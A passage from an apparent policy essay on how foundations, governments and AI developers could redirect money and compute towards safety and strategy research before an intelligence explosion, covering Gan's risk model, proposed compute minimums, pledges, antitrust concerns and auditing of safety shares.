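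How much time a group should spend preparing for automation depends on the questions it studies. A team designing a reporting law that must be ready by May 2027 should spend nearly all its time on the law, while a team working on how to divide up galaxies should mostly prepare for automation. For a group with a mixture of questions, 30% is a reasonable starting point, partly because saving notes and marking errors takes little extra time when researchers are already doing the work.

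### Moving a foundation's money

When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for many grantees. She suggested tracking this spending separately, so that managers could see whether it was growing as fast as AI's usefulness. If AI labour is 2% of a foundation's spending now and should be half in six years, its share must grow by about 70% a year.

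Cotra would also shift grants towards work that AI does well. If AI becomes very good at mathematics, for example, a foundation could fund more mathematical safety research. That makes sense for a safety budget, but it would tend to take money away from strategy, which AI may get better at later than mathematics. A foundation that wants to fund both safety research and strategy should give strategy its own budget.

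To protect itself against rising compute prices, a foundation could hold shares in chip companies or buy chips. Suppose it keeps 20% of a $1 billion fund in assets that rise in line with the price of compute. If that price rose tenfold, the fund would be worth $2.8 billion and could buy 28% as much AI labour as before, compared with 10% without the hedge. But shares may rise less than the price of compute. If they only tripled, the fund could buy 14% as much. And if AI disappointed investors and the shares halved, the foundation would lose a tenth of its money.

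Chips are a more direct hedge than shares because a foundation could rent them out until crunch time and then use them itself. It would still need a deal with a developer to run the best models on them, and a developer that refuses to sell access might refuse such a deal too.

Approval is harder to fix than price. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee typically finds a grant and persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior. If AI had already automated much of the foundation's work, its leaders would know from experience how useful AI was, and AI could help run the new projects. Cotra worries more that AI might be excellent at mathematics or at planning a factory but still make terrible mistakes in grantmaking. The AI team's staff, about 45 people at the time, would then have to spend far more money without AI's help and without first-hand evidence that it was time to do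 so.

They might also hesitate for fear of a false alarm. Wiblin imagined running a foundation that saw early signs of an intelligence explosion, spent $10 billion, and had nothing to show for it when the signs faded. Cotra agreed that this fear could easily cause delay.

But a foundation doesn't have to be sure the alarm is real. Suppose a dollar spent on AI labour does five times as much good as an ordinary grant if the alarm is real, and a fifth as much if it is false. Spending on AI labour then does more good on average than ordinary grants if the chance of a real alarm is above one in six.

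A foundation can limit its losses from a false alarm by spending in stages. It might release $500 million in the first month and double the amount each month while the evidence holds up and the AI labour produces useful work. A false alarm that became obvious after a month would cost 5% of the $10 billion. If the alarm were real, total spending would reach $7.5 billion within four months. The board should choose the warning signs, the first payment and the people in charge before crunch time.

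### What governments should start early

MacAskill and Moorhouse list six kinds of preparation. Governments can contribute to all of them, and companies, voters and researchers can help with several.

| Preparation | What people could do now |
|---|---|
| Prevent extreme concentration of power | Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep the best models available to many groups |
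| Put responsible people in charge | Support careful politicians and company leaders, and hold them to account |
| Build tools for collective decisions | Develop AI forecasters, policy advisers and argument checkers |
| Remove obstacles to using AI | Change procurement and data rules, and train officials |
| Design institutions for new problems | Work on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space |
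| Raise awareness and understanding | Brief decision makers, and develop a few experts on each problem |

In March 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments revise or waive the rules that restrict access, sign confidentiality agreements with developers that cover future models, and start training staff. If a security review takes nine months and a developer releases a new model every two months, officials will always be at least four models behind. Approving a secure system that can run successive models would shorten the wait.

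Better access won't speed up everything. Cotra would work now on whatever AI will be worst at during crunch time. Her first example is physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. AI might design an excellent mask but be little help in making ten billion of them. Cotra thinks AI will probably be better at making plans than at carrying them out, because feedback from a year-long project with thousands of workers comes too slowly to train on.

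AI could work out terms that suit both the United States and China, but public agreement would still be slow because people from both countries would probably have to meet, discuss the terms and feel comfortable with the result. Officials could hold regular meetings now, before there is a treaty to sign.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of this preparation costs little if no intelligence explosion comes. That is true of meetings, training and better procurement rules, which would be useful anyway, but less true of vaccines, which expire. A government should therefore buy vaccines partly for their value against ordinary outbreaks.

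### Signs that preparation is failing

A tool can work well and still go unused. Forethought points out that an organisation adopts a tool only if someone inside it is willing to risk their reputation and resources on it. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can act fast on a chance of profit. A ministry has no such incentive, so the tool's builders need to find an official with a decision to make and ask what would help. The number of accounts is weak evidence that the tool is useful. If, after six months, no official can name a decision that it changed, the project is probably failing.

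Trouble judging AI's work is harder to notice because the reports may look excellent. Nobody can fully check a scenario for 2030 until 2030. Researchers can test the method on past events, but this may not show how well it would work for an intelligence explosion. They can also test the reviewers by planting 20 serious errors in a batch of reports. If the reviewers find only eight, the group should slow down or improve its checking before it orders more reports. One online commenter suggested having a trusted AI grade today's strategic advice ten years from now, and asking forecasters to predict those grades now. The forecasts would give people some guidance, but they would be relying on one AI system's judgement to assess another's.

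A foundation can test whether it can redirect its budget quickly by holding a drill. It could try to move $10 million from ordinary grants to AI labour within two weeks, for a project worth funding anyway, and record where the request is delayed. If the transfer takes four months, the same delay would use up a third of a 12-month crunch time.

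## Getting developers to spend more on safety and strategy

Developers will control most of the AI labour, however well foundations and ministries prepare. They can devote a larger share of it to safety only by taking chips from other uses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled which use they should cut.

### Who should give up the compute

The model follows one developer for 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At "full speed", the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

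The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The monthly risk of this is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having models of a given capability in use for a month, k is the danger of each step up in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but S also has longer to grow before the most dangerous models arrive. If s is the safety share, S grows at a rate proportional to

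½ + ½ √(s/5%)

Half of what the developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it can come from studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 15% makes safety knowledge grow only 37% faster.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

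The extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's main comparison, taking a percentage point from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because it also slows progress and gives safety knowledge more time. But it delays the finish, when capability research stops and its chips become available to customers. If customers can use all those chips at once, they lose 68% more when a point is taken from research than when it is taken from them, so the compute should come from customers. If they can't use any of the freed chips, they lose 6% less, and some of the compute should come from research too. The answer changes when customers' share of compute after the finish passes 63.5%.

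In the baseline, customers end up with 95% of compute, so more compute for safety means fewer services for them. A constant safety share of 14.8% cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early cuts it to 51% for the same loss of services, because early knowledge reduces all the later danger and customers lose less while models are weaker. Under that plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the time AI is halfway to its final capability. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

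The table shows the probability of catastrophe, starting from 75%, if the regulator lets customers lose more.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers give up compute | Research may also give some up | Research may also give some up, and customers can't use its freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

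Slowing capability research hardly matters in the first row but matters a lot in the third, because customers with little compute left suffer more from each further cut.

### What the results depend on

The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, the group's own figure for a well-regulated slowdown. This implies that eight months of safety research at a 5% share would halve all later danger. Gan also assumes that lessons from early models are just as useful for far more capable ones.

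If this is too optimistic, extra safety compute helps much less. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is the same, a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the developer finishes.

Whether a developer should take extra safety compute from capability research or from customers depends on how it already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64%, some of the extra should come from that research, regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's registration statement for its share listing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that went to free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan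 nevertheless concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

A regulator might have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested how well this would do under 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, a constant plan chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best plan chosen with full knowledge. The productivity of safety research barely affects which affordable plan is best, though it does affect how much danger remains.

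In the other three versions, each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities a fifth as much as capability research would. Choosing the share in advance then loses up to 5.9 points, because the spillover makes the finish come sooner and saves services that a better-informed regulator would have used for more safety. So governments needn't wait for proof that safety research works before setting a share, but they should measure how much that research speeds up capabilities.

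The model includes only one developer, which has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator. Gan deals with competing developers in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Adding strategy research to the model

Gan's model doesn't include strategy research. The only catastrophe in the model is misaligned AI escaping human control, so a president seizing power with obedient AI doesn't count as one. Diplomacy might lengthen the time before a rival catches up, but the extra time wouldn't help in the model, because none of Gan's baseline plans uses more than 5.5 of the 12 months of delay already allowed.

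To include strategy, the model would need not only a fourth use for compute but also a second danger, such as a seizure of power, and a stock of strategic knowledge that reduces it. That knowledge should help only if someone uses it, and should lose its value once the relevant decision has passed. Strategy research could also change the regulator's limits, for example through a treaty that makes a longer delay safe. There is little evidence for estimating the size of any of these effects.

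Strategy research would need very little compute. In Gan's model, the equivalent of 1,000 researchers would need 0.005% of compute, and diverting that from customers for 18 months would affect them about as much as losing 45 minutes of average service. That share is too small for a compute quota to track, so a commitment on strategy should instead state how many full-time researchers' worth of AI labour the developer will provide, which models these AI researchers will run on, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

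### Minimum shares and waiting periods

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a much larger shift than Gan's baseline. American developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of its share in Gan's full-speed case. Serving customers would let companies keep earning revenue. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI fully automates software engineering, and recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5–20% now.

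In the longer run the group would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, with outside assessors making the estimates. It objects to constant shares because they add most of the extra time early, when AI is weaker. It thinks time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

Gan's plans instead concentrate both the safety compute and any cuts to capability research near the start. The main disagreement is over whether safety research on early models teaches people much about later ones. In Gan's model, safety compute should rise relative to customer compute only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the 18 months. Strategy research could easily become that much more productive if AI gets good at it late.

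In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators in every leading developer, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. None of the steps sets a share of resources for safety. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

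On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build a more capable one. This could change how developers divide AI labour without imposing a quota, because the newest model could work on safety and strategy during the wait while capability researchers used an older one. If a developer produced a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its capability research about one generation behind. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar rule with a nine-month gap.

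Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). So its six-week training delay came with a shift of human labour, which makes the "caution after incidents" scenario a little more plausible. But security and monitoring aren't safety research, and the list doesn't include strategy.

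### Pledges, yearly increases, contracts and law

Companies can make voluntary pledges quickly and withdraw them just as quickly. OpenAI's 20% promise had little effect on its budget. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

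Competition is a weaker excuse for breaking a pledge to support strategy research, because giving up 0.005% of compute won't decide a race. A developer might still dislike what the researchers conclude, so the pledge should protect the researchers' right to publish.

A developer could raise its safety share every year instead of all at once. This would give safety teams time to find good projects and learn to use the extra compute. But a company that started at 6% and added five percentage points a year would need four years to pass 25%. If crunch time began after two years, the share would be only 16%, and a 12-month crunch time would allow perhaps one more increase. A better plan would tie the increases to the models' capabilities, as Cotra suggests, with a yearly increase as the minimum. For example, the share could rise by ten points once AI leads half of a developer's research.

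A contract between companies addresses their fear of slowing down alone. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. A similar contract could set the share of compute that each company devotes to safety. It might take effect only when the three leading developers had signed, and require any company that missed its share to donate the missing compute to outside researchers. A company with a million chips that promised 25% and delivered 20% would owe them the use of 50,000 chips for the same period.

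Competitors who agree to restrict their products may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

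If public statements can lead to a lawsuit, a signed contract is presumably easier to challenge in court. A minimum for safety sounds easier to defend than a maximum for capability research, but reserving 70% for customers and 25% for safety would leave at most 5% for capability research. Strategy has an advantage here too, since each company could provide the AI labour without an agreement with its rivals.

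A law could bind every developer, so they wouldn't need a private agreement. The AI Futures Project adds that compute minimums apply to all companies equally, so a government couldn't easily use them to punish one it disliked. Risk assessments depend more on judgement and are easier to abuse.

Passing such a law would be hard, however. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, 56 of which Democrats will hold. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Some Democrats want to go much further than minimum shares. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would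 ban superintelligent AI.

### Defining and auditing a share

Any minimum share of compute for safety research gives a company a reason to label more of its work as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the work instead of proving that it is about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it towards 25% if the rule seemed to work.

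Requiring companies to publish their safety research could make it less relevant. Companies would keep their best code and training methods out of any experiment whose details they had to reveal, so safety researchers might end up studying systems quite unlike the leading models. Exceptions for sensitive code would help, but auditors would then have to judge which were justified.

Publication suits public-interest strategy research better, because a study of how courts should supervise government AI rarely needs secret code. Publication would also help separate that work from private strategy, since no company would publish its analysis of a rival's release plans. It is unclear whether strategy research would count towards the minimum. The proposal lets companies meet the minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits, which might include strategy groups if the regulator defined safety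 broadly enough.

A developer could greatly increase its reported safety share by relabelling other work as safety research. Suppose it spends 6% of its compute on safety research, 30% on running internal agents, and a fifth as much, or 6%, on monitoring those agents. Counting the monitoring as safety research would double the safety share to 12% without adding any research. A developer could also inflate its customer share by selling compute to an outside firm that generates training data and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

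Auditors would also need better records. According to its registration statement, Anthropic assesses its compute as one pool, "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its published 6% figure relied on best-effort labels for a single week. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors. Gan notes that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety, so those auditors have no required share to check against.

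### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

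Amodei's September essay assigns such evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. It doesn't include measuring how the company divides its compute or labour. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably work out part of that division from internal systems, but they would face the same incomplete labels as Anthropic's own staff. At OpenAI, whether assessors could do this depends on what each one's agreement covers.

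If a developer promised to spend a certain share of its compute on safety, checking that promise would be part of the job Amodei describes. The developer would have to label each large workload when it starts, so that assessors could examine a random sample. If 30 of 200 sampled workloads labelled as safety turned out to be capability research, a reported share of 20% would fall to about 17%, assuming the workloads were of similar size. A promise on strategy would be easier to check. The assessors could count the AI researchers working on it, read their questions and reports, and ask whether managers had withheld any reports.
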